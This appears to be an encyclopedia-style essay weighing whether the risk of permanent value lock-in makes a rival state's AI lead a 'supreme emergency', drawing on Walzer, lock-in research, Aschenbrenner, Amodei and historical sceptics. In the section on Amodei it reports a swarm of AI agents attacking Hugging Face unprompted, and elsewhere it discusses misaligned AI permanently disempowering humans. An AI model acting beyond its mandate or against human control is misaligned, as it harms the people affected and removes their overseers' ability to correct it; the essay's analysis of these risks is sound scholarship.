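# Permanent value lock-in as a reason to treat a rival's AI lead as an emergency

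## What a supreme emergency is and what lock-in means

Permanent value lock-in is a hypothetical outcome in which the values of those who hold power become fixed for as long as their civilisation lasts. Writers on the long-run future discuss it mostly in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Some writers argue that a state with an AI lead, meaning markedly more capable AI than any other state has, might be able to make its own rule and values permanent. They conclude that a rival's lead is an emergency that justifies steps a government would otherwise refuse to take. The argument combines the idea of a "supreme emergency", from the ethics of war, with the idea of lock-in, from the study of the far future.

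### Supreme emergency

*Making Sense of ‘Public’ Emergencies* (Tanguay-Renaud, 2009) defines an emergency as a situation with a risk of significant harm and a need to act urgently to avert or lessen it. People often cite emergencies to excuse crossing a red light or breaking a promise. The political philosopher Michael Walzer described a much rarer kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a state fighting a just war may deliberately attack civilians, which he otherwise holds that nobody may do, only if the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

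In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), Bellamy finds two requirements in imminence. The danger must be present and real, since fear of a future danger is not enough, and it must leave leaders with no alternative. Walzer says explicitly that even an ultimate threat does not permit attacks on the innocent while other means of fighting and winning remain.

Walzer is wary of claims about the nature of the danger, because governments at war routinely describe their enemies as monstrous. When people cannot agree on how serious a danger is, they also tend to decide by how close it is. Defeat might mean a small loss of territory, an indemnity, a new constitution, the end of national independence or the murder of millions, and Walzer thinks these differences matter even when defeat is equally close. He uses Nazism as his standard, and thinks its final victory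 would have been "immeasurably awful". He is inclined to extend the exemption to a threat of enslavement or extermination against a single nation, "though not without hesitation and worry", because he gives special weight to the survival of political communities.

Walzer worked through the case of the British bombing of German cities. In June 1940 a British directive still forbade indiscriminate bombing. That November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received instructions simply to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 its orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. The policy killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Walzer dates the supreme emergency from the summer of 1940, after the defeat of France, to the summer of 1942. As Bellamy reads him, the bombing was justified in those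 years but not afterwards, once the United States and the Soviet Union had entered the war and Germany had suffered its first reversals. Walzer thinks people's rights remain in full force during the emergency, so a government that overrides them does wrong even when it has to.

Bellamy rejects the exemption. He argues that it contradicts Walzer's own theory of individual rights, that it weakens the most important limit on modern war, and that attacking civilians is never a strategic necessity. He also points out that the model case is partly invented, since Britain in 1940 had considerable help from the Commonwealth and had options other than bombing cities. Walzer knew this and treated the case as a thought experiment. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, partly on the ground that the doctrine is "tightly cabined". Anyone who loosens the conditions to cover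 a new kind of danger cannot use that argument.

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill, who used it in the first months of the Second World War, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway and cut off Germany's supply of Swedish ore. Walzer thinks there was no supreme emergency at that point. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and he calls the violation of Norwegian neutrality "only a piece of expediency". Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore kept flowing for the rest of the war.

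### Threshold deontology and the extension to AI

Walzer's exemption has the structure of threshold deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. An absolutist refuses to do such acts whatever happens; Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A threshold deontologist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, follows moral rules up to a point and lets consequences decide beyond it. She might refuse to torture an innocent man to save two lives but agree to do it to save a thousand. Some versions fix the threshold, while others raise it with the gravity of the wrong, so that a minor wrong needs much less to justify it.

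It remains difficult to say where the threshold lies. If saving a thousand lives justifies torture, it is hard to explain why saving nine hundred does not. A threshold also has odd implications for cases just below it. If the number of people at risk is one short, it may seem permissible to put one more person in danger so that killing an innocent person becomes permissible and saves everyone. Philosophers mostly state these puzzles in terms of deaths. A permanent tyranny might kill relatively few people and still be terrible, so anyone who calls it a supreme emergency has to explain how to compare it with a threshold measured in lives.

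Walzer devised his exemption for the killing of civilians in war, so applying it to AI policy extends it. Here the emergency measures include a crash programme to build advanced AI, reduced safety work, secrecy, and sabotage of a rival's programme. These are in one respect easier to justify, because none aims to kill civilians. A crash programme in itself breaks no obvious moral rule, so on a sliding threshold a threat well short of a Nazi victory might justify it.

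The case is harder in other respects. States that compete over AI may be at peace, and Walzer has separate rules about who may strike first. He allows a first strike only under "sufficient threat", which requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. The military preparation typical of an arms race does not count unless it breaks an agreed limit. Walzer's 2006 preface allows more room for force short of war, such as embargoes, against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or massacre, and some kinds of sabotage might qualify. Reduced safety work raises a different problem because it endangers people in countries that have no part in the rivalry, whose position is roughly that of the Norwegians in 1940.

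### Two definitions of lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and much less afterwards, with only a small set of possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are the ones an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still having to treat things like the weather as random. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition, and so does a future in which independent groups spread through space in different directions and can never again coordinate.

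In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote this definition but decline to use it, because whether a change is possible depends on whose abilities count. That is hard to settle when the relevant actors include, for example, AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. Such a system could perhaps alter the social order but never will.

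The choice between the definitions affects the emergency argument. Suppose a ruling party could repeal its founding doctrine at any time but never will, for reasons a good observer could list. The doctrine is locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition. Under Ord's, it is locked in if only the abilities of the party's subjects count, but not if the party's own abilities do. Now suppose a free society has argued about slavery for centuries and will almost certainly never bring it back. That is also lock-in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, even though voters could change the law at the next election. They acknowledge that their definition has the drawback of not distinguishing a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

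Under the forecasting definition, lock-in is not bad in itself. Some of it may be desirable, and *AGI and Lock-in* mentions basic human rights as something worth making predictable for a very long time. Anyone who calls a rival's lock-in a catastrophe must therefore show both that the rival's values are bad and, separately, that nobody could undo the result. Ord's definition already includes the loss of options. This makes it closer to finality, which means that a harm leaves no later chance of reversal or rescue. Much of the alarm about permanent rule seems to come from finality. However, anyone using Ord's definition must say who has lost the power to change things.

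Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call lock-in "permanent" if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also care about shorter periods, provided that these last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. The emergency argument would probably still hold for much shorter periods, since a tyranny of three thousand years would already span about a hundred generations.

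### Who rules, what they value, and how far it reaches

Power lock-in concerns who rules, while value lock-in concerns the values that powerful actors hold and enforce. Either can exist without the other. In the Soviet Union and China, the Communist Party kept power through changes of leader while its doctrine changed. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. Conversely, a constitution or a set of AI systems might enforce a religion, or a ban on certain weapons, through any number of changes of ruler. A regime that wanted both kinds of lock-in could try to build AI systems with a standing instruction to do what a particular group of people would have wanted.

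Lock-in can also be limited to one country. A regime that never changes there is a calamity for its people, but the rest of the world remains free to develop, and perhaps to undermine it. Foreign powers have ended many regimes that were meant to last, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which fell after twelve years. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier.

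Global value lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, requires that every powerful actor in the civilisation hold values from a much narrower range than was once possible, and that none is at all likely to adopt values from outside it. This could happen without conquest in the usual sense. They suggest that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance might only have to watch everyone else closely enough to prevent weapons of mass destruction, the growth of a comparable competitor, and escape into space. Other countries could presumably keep their governments and flags, but they could not build anything able to challenge the dominant institution. Fear of a rival's AI lead is largely fear of this global outcome, and evidence that AI could entrench a dictator at home does not by itself show that he could entrench himself everywhere.

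### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument that a rival's AI lead is a supreme emergency runs as follows.

1. The rival's lead could become a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no other actor or coalition could resist the leader.
2. A state with that advantage could make its rule and values last indefinitely. This is the permanence claim.
3. Those values would be very bad.
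4. Permanent rule of that kind is grave enough for a supreme emergency.
5. Emergency measures would prevent it without causing something as bad.

If all five premises are true, the state on whose behalf someone makes the claim may do things that would ordinarily be wrong. The premises need different kinds of evidence. Whether a lead could become decisive, and whether its holder could then make its rule last, are questions about technology and power. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether very stable institutions are feasible with AGI and contains little about how likely anyone is to build them, so it supports the claim that such rule could be permanent but not that it would be. The premise about bad values concerns a particular rival, and it has to hold for the distant future as well as for the present leadership. The premise that such rule is grave enough is a moral claim, and the disputes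 over Walzer's second condition and where thresholds lie are both relevant to it.

The last premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the remedy, while the fear concerns the rival. One emergency measure is to cut safety work to go faster, which raises the chance of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that if people keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without much progress on this problem, humans could be permanently disempowered. That would also be a form of lock-in, but no state would have won.

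Walzer's first condition, that the danger be close, is not among the five premises. For Walzer, a serious but distant danger is not a supreme emergency, so even a permanent tyranny would not qualify if it were remote. Permanence affects how grave the danger is, but it affects nearness only indirectly, through the time left to act. If nobody could reverse the outcome, the last chance to prevent it would come before the lock-in, possibly years before the worst of the harm, and a government might run out of alternatives while the tyranny was still some way off. How soon that last chance would come depends on when a rival could turn its lead into a decisive advantage, which the permanence claim does not establish.

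## The case that permanence makes a rival's lead an emergency

Much of this case comes from two people in the American AI industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set it out in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued it in several essays, including *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The rival they have in mind is China, particularly the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so some of the policies Amodei recommends would also help his business, though that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

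### A ruler who needs nobody's help

Dictators have always depended on soldiers willing to fire on crowds and policemen willing to arrest their neighbours, any of whom may refuse or change sides. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, could end this dependence. A dictator could police the population with millions of AI-controlled robots. AI systems loyal to him could assess every citizen individually for signs of dissent, and near-perfect lie detection would expose people who hid their opinions. Most important, in Aschenbrenner's view, a single leader could control the entire robotic army and police. Robots that obeyed his every order would not join an officer's coup or be won over by a crowd. If superintelligence "could eliminate basically all historical threats to a dictator's rule", as Aschenbrenner concludes, a dictatorship might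 become permanent for the first time.

Amodei similarly argues that autocracies today can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. He had already suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow. In the 2026 essay, he describes how armed drones could follow every citizen around. Surveillance systems could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never shown it in word or action. A personal AI agent that had known someone for years could shape all of their opinions. Another AI could advise the ruler on how to combine these tools.

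Aschenbrenner's robots and lie detectors stop people from acting on their dissent, while a personal agent that shapes opinions would leave fewer dissenters to find. That effect is closer to value lock-in, whereas an obedient army mainly supports power lock-in. An army that obeys one man also protects him only while he lives, and neither writer explains how such a system would pass to a successor. According to Caplan, succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China.

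The argument also assumes that the dictator's AI is obedient. Aschenbrenner himself expects new technical problems in ensuring that people can trust and control superhuman AI, and he thinks a close race would make these extremely difficult to manage. He also warns that China, if it stole American models, could overtake the United States by being less cautious. But a less cautious government would be more likely to end up with misaligned AI instead of a loyal robot army. That outcome might be just as permanent, but the CCP would not control it.

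One reason to fear a permanent regime is that its values are bad. Aschenbrenner lists many of the CCP's abuses, including putting a million Uyghurs in camps and crushing a free Hong Kong. He admits that he does not know what the party intends, and that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. His other reason is that he does not know which values are right, so he supports democracy and wants institutions that let people experiment and correct their mistakes. If the harm is losing the ability to correct mistakes, it would occur even under fairly decent rulers. The emergency argument then does not have to show that the rival's values would still be very bad in the distant future, which would be difficult because nobody knows what Chinese leaders will believe in a thousand years. The same reasoning counts against any other winner, though, and Aschenbrenner concedes that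 anyone with such power would find it hard not to use it.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

None of this directly threatens people outside China unless an AI lead also gives the CCP power over them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very rapid.

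The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological gap can decide a battle. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years, so the war does little to show that such a gap lets the winner control what happens afterwards.

Many countries that fear China have nuclear weapons or an ally that does, and might hope to deter it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would likely defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amodei also worries about submarines, and adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He is less sure than Aschenbrenner, and says these things may turn out to be infeasible, but thinks too much is at stake to rely on that. This is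 a sensible reason for precautions but a weaker basis for claiming a supreme emergency, which on Walzer's account requires a present and real danger.

Amodei also thinks the leader may pull further ahead, because each generation of AI can help to build the next. Other countries could build their own drones and cyberdefences, but he thinks these would work only if those countries had comparably powerful AI, so they would not protect a country that had fallen far behind.

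In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) objects that people who make this argument rarely explain what a lead is. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and government offices. A better model doesn't supply the minerals, energy, factories and trained military units that drones require. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it lasts and changes what one side can do to the other.

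Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that superintelligence would automate the factories too. But that would take years, and leads may be hard to keep. He says China could catch up with the United States by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. Other countries could presumably steal from China as well, unless it guarded its secrets much better than American companies have.

### Winning without conquest

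A state with a decisive advantage might outgrow everyone else, so it would not have to invade anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks full automation could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew at 30 per cent a year while the other grew at 3 per cent, the first economy would be about ten times as large after a decade. It could then produce far more weapons than any opponent.

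A government that could disable other countries' nuclear forces, or shut down their armies by hacking, might also get its way just by threatening to do so. Aschenbrenner mentions using small swarms of drones to threaten every opposing leader with instant death. Amodei suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country. In that case, there might never be a clear moment when its government knew what was happening and a nuclear response would be appropriate.

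A third possibility is dependence. Neither writer says much about how China might use it, though Amodei notes that the CCP exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. A clearer example comes from the United States. In a July 2025 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommends expanding American computing power abroad, partly to align "swing states" more closely with the United States. A country that ran its banks, hospitals and army on another state's AI would find it hard to defy that state. But its dependence is unlikely to be permanent, because it could change suppliers unless the leading state also stopped everyone else from building comparable AI.

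Aschenbrenner explains how a leader could arrange this, although he is writing about an American victory. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China and its other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. They would agree because they would know they could not win.

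A victorious China could make the same offer, and other countries could then never build the AI they would need to renegotiate. That would come close to global lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe it. How bad it would be depends on what else China demanded. If China banned rival AI systems and otherwise left people alone, other countries could keep elections, religions and economic policies that the CCP disliked. But they would have permanently lost the ability to refuse if China later asked for more.

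### Lock-in inside one country

Amodei thinks AI-enabled autocracy would be terrible even if nobody came to dominate the world. If several powers had comparable AI, the world could still divide into autocratic blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could defeat the others, and each could go on repressing a population that had no powerful AI of its own. He thinks the Chinese people themselves would be the most likely victims of the CCP's repression.

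People elsewhere would suffer less directly. They would share the world with a government they could never expect to fall and whose soldiers could never refuse an order to attack. Other rulers could buy its methods. Amodei suspects that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that import its surveillance technology. These harms are serious, but countries outside the blocs would survive and could still defend themselves, so they would not face the kind of catastrophe Walzer had in mind.

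A government does not need an AI lead to lock in its rule at home. China would need only AI good enough to control its own population, and it might have that while well behind the United States. The United States could win the race and China could still become a permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner's deal would even guarantee that Americans left such a dictatorship alone. Amodei wants democracies to do more about autocracies. He hopes that a dominant coalition could "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses", and he wants to help democratic intelligence services weaken them from the inside.

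So anyone whose main concern is the Chinese population has a reason to keep advanced AI out of the CCP's hands altogether, or to intervene later. Both goals are much more ambitious than staying ahead. On this argument, a Chinese lead is an emergency for Americans only if it could result in something close to lock-in of the whole world. It would be enough if China could dictate terms to the United States indefinitely, even if some other countries remained out of its reach.

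### What is new since the Cold War

During the Cold War, the United States could fall behind the Soviet Union in some weapon and still hope to catch up or to outlast the regime. Nuclear deterrence kept the Soviet Union from winning outright, and the Soviet system eventually collapsed, largely from within. The case for treating a rival's AI lead as an emergency is that AI might remove both protections. Deterrence would no longer hold if the rival could disarm its opponents, and there would be much less reason to expect the regime to collapse if its police and army consisted of obedient machines. Under the permanence claim, a government that fell far enough behind in AI could not hope to catch up or to outlast the rival regime.

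Aschenbrenner thinks this also undermines arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their nuclear arsenals because each still had thousands of warheads, and a secret crash programme would not have given either a decisive advantage. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win outright by cheating on an agreement, and every party would know this. He therefore calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", and suggests that a country months behind could be left behind permanently.

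Both writers believe there is little time. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American companies would leak crucial AGI research within 12 to 24 months if they did not tighten security. That period has passed and China has not taken a clear lead, although the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) says Chinese companies' models are by some measures as capable as American ones. Amodei thinks powerful AI will very likely arrive while China is still several years behind in producing advanced chips. If he is right, the United States could have the most influence on the outcome during those years, before anyone had locked anything in.

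### What the holders want governments to do

Aschenbrenner considers it most urgent to lock down AI companies so that China cannot steal their algorithms or finished models. He also wants the largest datacentres to be in the United States, and AI companies to work with the military and the intelligence services. In his next chapter, "The Project", he looks ahead to a government AGI programme, the nearest thing in either writer's work to a crash programme. He does not ask for less safety work. He hopes that an alliance of democracies will have a lead of about two years and can use some of it for safety work, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. With a lead of only two months, he expects that the United States would almost certainly race ahead with no margin for caution.

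In January 2026 Amodei said that refusing to sell chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres to the CCP was perhaps the most important single action available. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and a coalition of democracies that uses AI for defence, with limits to stop governments from turning it against their own citizens. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that Amodei and the American research institute RAND call the coalition strategy the "entente". Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed and would damage US national security.

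By September Amodei had become more worried about AI itself. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he therefore called on companies to slow how fast they improve their models. His view of China did not change. Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the CCP. Amodei says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world for two reasons. The Chinese projects would run risks with misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily. Neither reason depends on permanence, since military domination, for example, would be a grave danger even if it lasted only thirty years.

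His view of cooperation changed more. In January he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. In September, the Korea Times reports, he wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also supported continued export controls and, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again favours talks with China but insists that authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

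If democracies may slow down only by the size of their lead, they need a large lead to slow down much. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028. In the better one, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes it, the American government closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation, and the United States gets a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as Amodei wants. He and Aschenbrenner both value a lead partly because it allows more safety work, so the fear of a permanent Chinese victory gives neither of them a reason to cut that work.

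Two senior American officials talk as though losing the AI race would be final. In June 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China won "there is no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI development, has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In these remarks neither man explains why nobody could later reverse a loss. Aschenbrenner and Amodei try to explain this.

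Aschenbrenner calls AGI "an existential challenge for the national security of the United States", and Amodei writes of an "existential imperative" to prevent the CCP from taking the lead. Neither describes the danger as a supreme emergency, and the word "emergency" does not appear in Aschenbrenner's chapter or in Amodei's January 2026 discussion of autocracy. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO worries humanity may not be mature enough for advanced AI* quotes another of Amodei's phrases, "the single most serious national security threat", but that phrase is about powerful AI in general, which he compares to the sudden appearance of a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

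These writers supply the premises about decisive advantage, permanence and bad values. They do not argue that the danger would justify breaking moral rules, and most of their proposals break none. A government can justify guarding its laboratories or refusing to sell chips without an emergency. Weakening a foreign government from the inside is harder to justify in peacetime, and attacking a rival's datacentres would be harder still. Aschenbrenner predicts that states will have a strong incentive to attempt such an attack, though he does not recommend it.

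## The case that permanence adds little

Sceptics have two main objections to the emergency argument. One is that people have predicted lasting tyranny from earlier technologies and regimes, and those predictions have mostly failed. The other is that nearly every frightened country thinks its values are in danger, so a doctrine that lets a state break moral rules to protect its values would apply far too often. Most of the writers who raised these objections were thinking about the atomic bomb, communism or terrorism, not AI.

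### Orwell's slave empires

In October 1945, Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism is likely when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible because almost anyone could make one. Only three or four countries seemed capable of the industrial effort the bomb required, so he expected two or three super-states to divide the world and tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other. They would use it, or threaten to, only against people who could not retaliate. None of them could conquer the others, and their subjects would lose all power to revolt. The result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

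The great powers have indeed avoided nuclear war with each other, but the bomb was of little use against rebels. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later, and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991. *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) points out that Orwell did not foresee what would happen when one of the super-states collapsed, though no one else did in 1945 either.

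Orwell's rule has no clear implication for AI. Training the most capable models takes enormous investment, which should favour despots, but anyone who steals a finished model can run copies of it. Aschenbrenner's worry that China will steal American algorithms is partly a worry that one state cannot keep AI to itself as a weapon. By Orwell's reasoning, that is also a reason to doubt that any state could stay dominant forever.

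### Hook, Russell and the nuclear monopoly

In 1958 the American philosopher Sidney Hook and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued about nuclear weapons in the magazine *New Leader*. Russell later wrote a note, which the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 77838* (2004) reproduces, saying they disagreed over whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory. Russell thought extermination would be worse, because communist rule might pass and the survivors could hope for something better. He later admitted that this appeal to hope was not a logical argument, and that Hook could have found plenty of examples against him.

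Russell (1961) explains his hope more fully in *Has Man a Future?*, where he imagines pleading for humanity before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. He argues that people discovered most of what they know in the last twelve generations, and that later ages could achieve far more if they had the time. This is an argument about keeping options open, much like Aschenbrenner's current argument for democracy. Russell used it to show that a tyranny people might outlive is better than extinction. The argument would be much weaker if the tyranny were certain to last as long as the species.

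Hook thought communist rule might well last if it covered the world. In a later essay, Hook (1962) argued that resistance would be much harder than it had been under Hitler, when some countries were still free or hostile to him. A communist dictatorship would set up its own fake underground to catch real rebels. If it also had a monopoly of nuclear weapons, it could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or face immediate destruction. The neighbours would reason that the fighters were going to die anyway, and would urge them to surrender to save the women and children.

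Hook was describing a world in which no free country had nuclear weapons, so the collapse of communism in Europe does not refute him. In his scenario, nobody outside could intervene and nobody inside could resist, which are two of the features that Aschenbrenner and Amodei now fear. But it never came about. The United States once had a nuclear monopoly, and scientists who had worked on the bomb warned in June 1945 that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. Russell notes that the Soviet Union took almost exactly four years after Hiroshima.

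Hook recalls that Russell urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted, whereas the American government offered to hand the monopoly over to an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb, and the West survived the loss of its lead. Hook also argued that the West did not have to choose between surrender and nuclear war, because the balance of terror could continue until both sides agreed to disarm under supervision. It has continued for more than sixty years since he wrote. A country that fell behind in AI might find a similar way to live with its rival, unless the rival could use its lead to disarm everyone else.

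### Kirkpatrick and 1989

In *Dictatorships and Double Standards* (1979), Jeane Kirkpatrick, later Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, made a more limited claim that influenced policy. She distinguished traditional autocracies from revolutionary communist regimes, which claim authority over the whole life of society. A traditional autocrat leaves property, religion and family life much as he found them, and often tolerates some opposition, which can grow into a democracy. Spain and Portugal were then becoming democracies, but no communist country had ever become one. She concluded that the history of the century gave "no grounds for expecting that radical totalitarian regimes will transform themselves".

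She did not say such regimes would last forever, but their apparent permanence was important to her advice. She thought President Carter had been wrong to help push out the Shah of Iran and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, even though both were dictators whose opponents accused them of torture, because the regimes that replaced them would be more repressive and much less likely to reform. If a communist takeover is irreversible, it is easier to justify arming a brutal government that prevents one.

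Ten years later, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Avineri (1991) attributes this to forces inside those countries and says Kirkpatrick "has been proved totally misguided". The American Interest's *why we need totalitarianism* (2015) says she was "more right than wrong", because formerly totalitarian countries went on to develop differently from formerly authoritarian ones. That argument supports her distinction between the two kinds of regime, but not her pessimism about whether totalitarian regimes could change.

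Most of her specific comparisons have held up better. She thought liberalisation was more likely in Brazil, Argentina and Chile than in Cuba, in Taiwan than in mainland China, and in South Korea than in North Korea. Those five countries became democracies, while Cuba, China and North Korea are still dictatorships. She also thought Zaire was more likely to liberalise than Angola, but Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in 1997. She was wrong about Nicaragua in the medium term, because the Sandinista revolutionaries who overthrew Somoza gave up power after losing an election in 1990. Their leader, Daniel Ortega, later returned to office and became a dictator. The record shows that even a well-informed observer could not tell in 1979 which of these regimes would last another ten years, but it does not show that such regimes always fall.

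Some people had stopped believing before 1989 that totalitarianism would last. A contributor to Partisan Review (1984) had once believed that totalitarian states were a new phase of social organisation, but now thought them "hardly more than Tartar courts equipped with modern technology". Walzer was another. Time's *What Has Happened to Totalitarianism?* describes his idea of "failed totalitarianism", in which an exhausted bureaucracy rules people who conform without believing. Such a regime has failed to lock in its values, although it may stay in power for a long time.

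Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" is the most famous failed claim of permanence, but foreign armies destroyed it, so we can learn little from its twelve years about how long it would have lasted if it had won. Avineri thinks a fascist regime is less likely to change from inside than a communist one. Communists had to lie constantly about the gap between the emancipation they promised and the repression they delivered, while the Nazis delivered the domination they promised. With no powerful enemies left, such a regime might have lasted much longer.

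### Why AI might be different

All of these regimes depended on people, who can change sides and eventually die. In Romania in December 1989, the army joined the revolution and the government fell. In Beijing earlier that year, one general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders obeyed and the Communist Party stayed in power. Even Hook's nuclear ultimatum would have needed missile crews willing to carry it out. After Stalin and Mao died, their successors abandoned important parts of the two men's policies.

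If Aschenbrenner is right about robot armies, a future dictator would not have to worry about generals who refuse orders. AI might also preserve his instructions after his death, though that is a separate technical problem. Earlier regimes relied on people even when they had modern technology, and in this scenario machines would replace those people. The history of earlier regimes is therefore poor evidence about what would happen to a regime run by machines.

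The sceptics can answer that Orwell, Hook and Kirkpatrick also had good reasons to think their own case was different. Orwell pointed to a new weapon, Hook to a global monopoly of that weapon, and Kirkpatrick to a kind of government that controlled far more of life than older dictatorships did. Superintelligence might also create new threats to a dictator. For example, the people who control the AI systems could fall out with each other, or the systems could turn out to be misaligned. The historical record cannot settle whether AI could keep a regime in place, because that is partly a technical question.

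The record is also weak evidence because if a prediction of permanent global tyranny had come true, nobody today would be free to examine it. Anyone who can examine the record will therefore find only false alarms, however large the danger was. This does not apply to tyranny in a single country, which outsiders could observe. The failed predictions are still a good reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about permanence, but a much weaker reason to think it is impossible.

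### Whose values are in danger?

The other objection would apply even if AI could make a regime permanent. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz, 2011) discusses two philosophers, Stephen Nathanson and C. A. J. Coady, who think Walzer's exemption is too easy to claim. Both conclude that the ban on deliberately killing civilians should have no exceptions.

In a 2006 article, Nathanson finds two different standards for a supreme emergency in Walzer's work. Walzer calls the Nazis a threat to "everything decent in our lives", but in other cases he usually describes the threat as the enslavement or extermination of a nation. The enslavement or extermination standard is fairly clear, but Nathanson doubts that Britain met it in 1940, and he expects people facing lesser disasters to reject it as too demanding. The standard Walzer applies to the Nazis could cover almost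 anything. Japan's atrocities in the Second World War were also systematic and enormous, yet Walzer does not think they created a supreme emergency. People who have lived for years under a brutal government may also reasonably feel that they are in one.

Nathanson's main example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. They came nowhere near enslaving or exterminating the American people, but many Americans felt that their civilisation was at risk and that any means of preventing further attacks was justified. He adds that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw the United States and Western culture as a threat to everything decent in their own lives. Both groups could sincerely claim the exemption, and the standard is too vague for either to show that the other is wrong.

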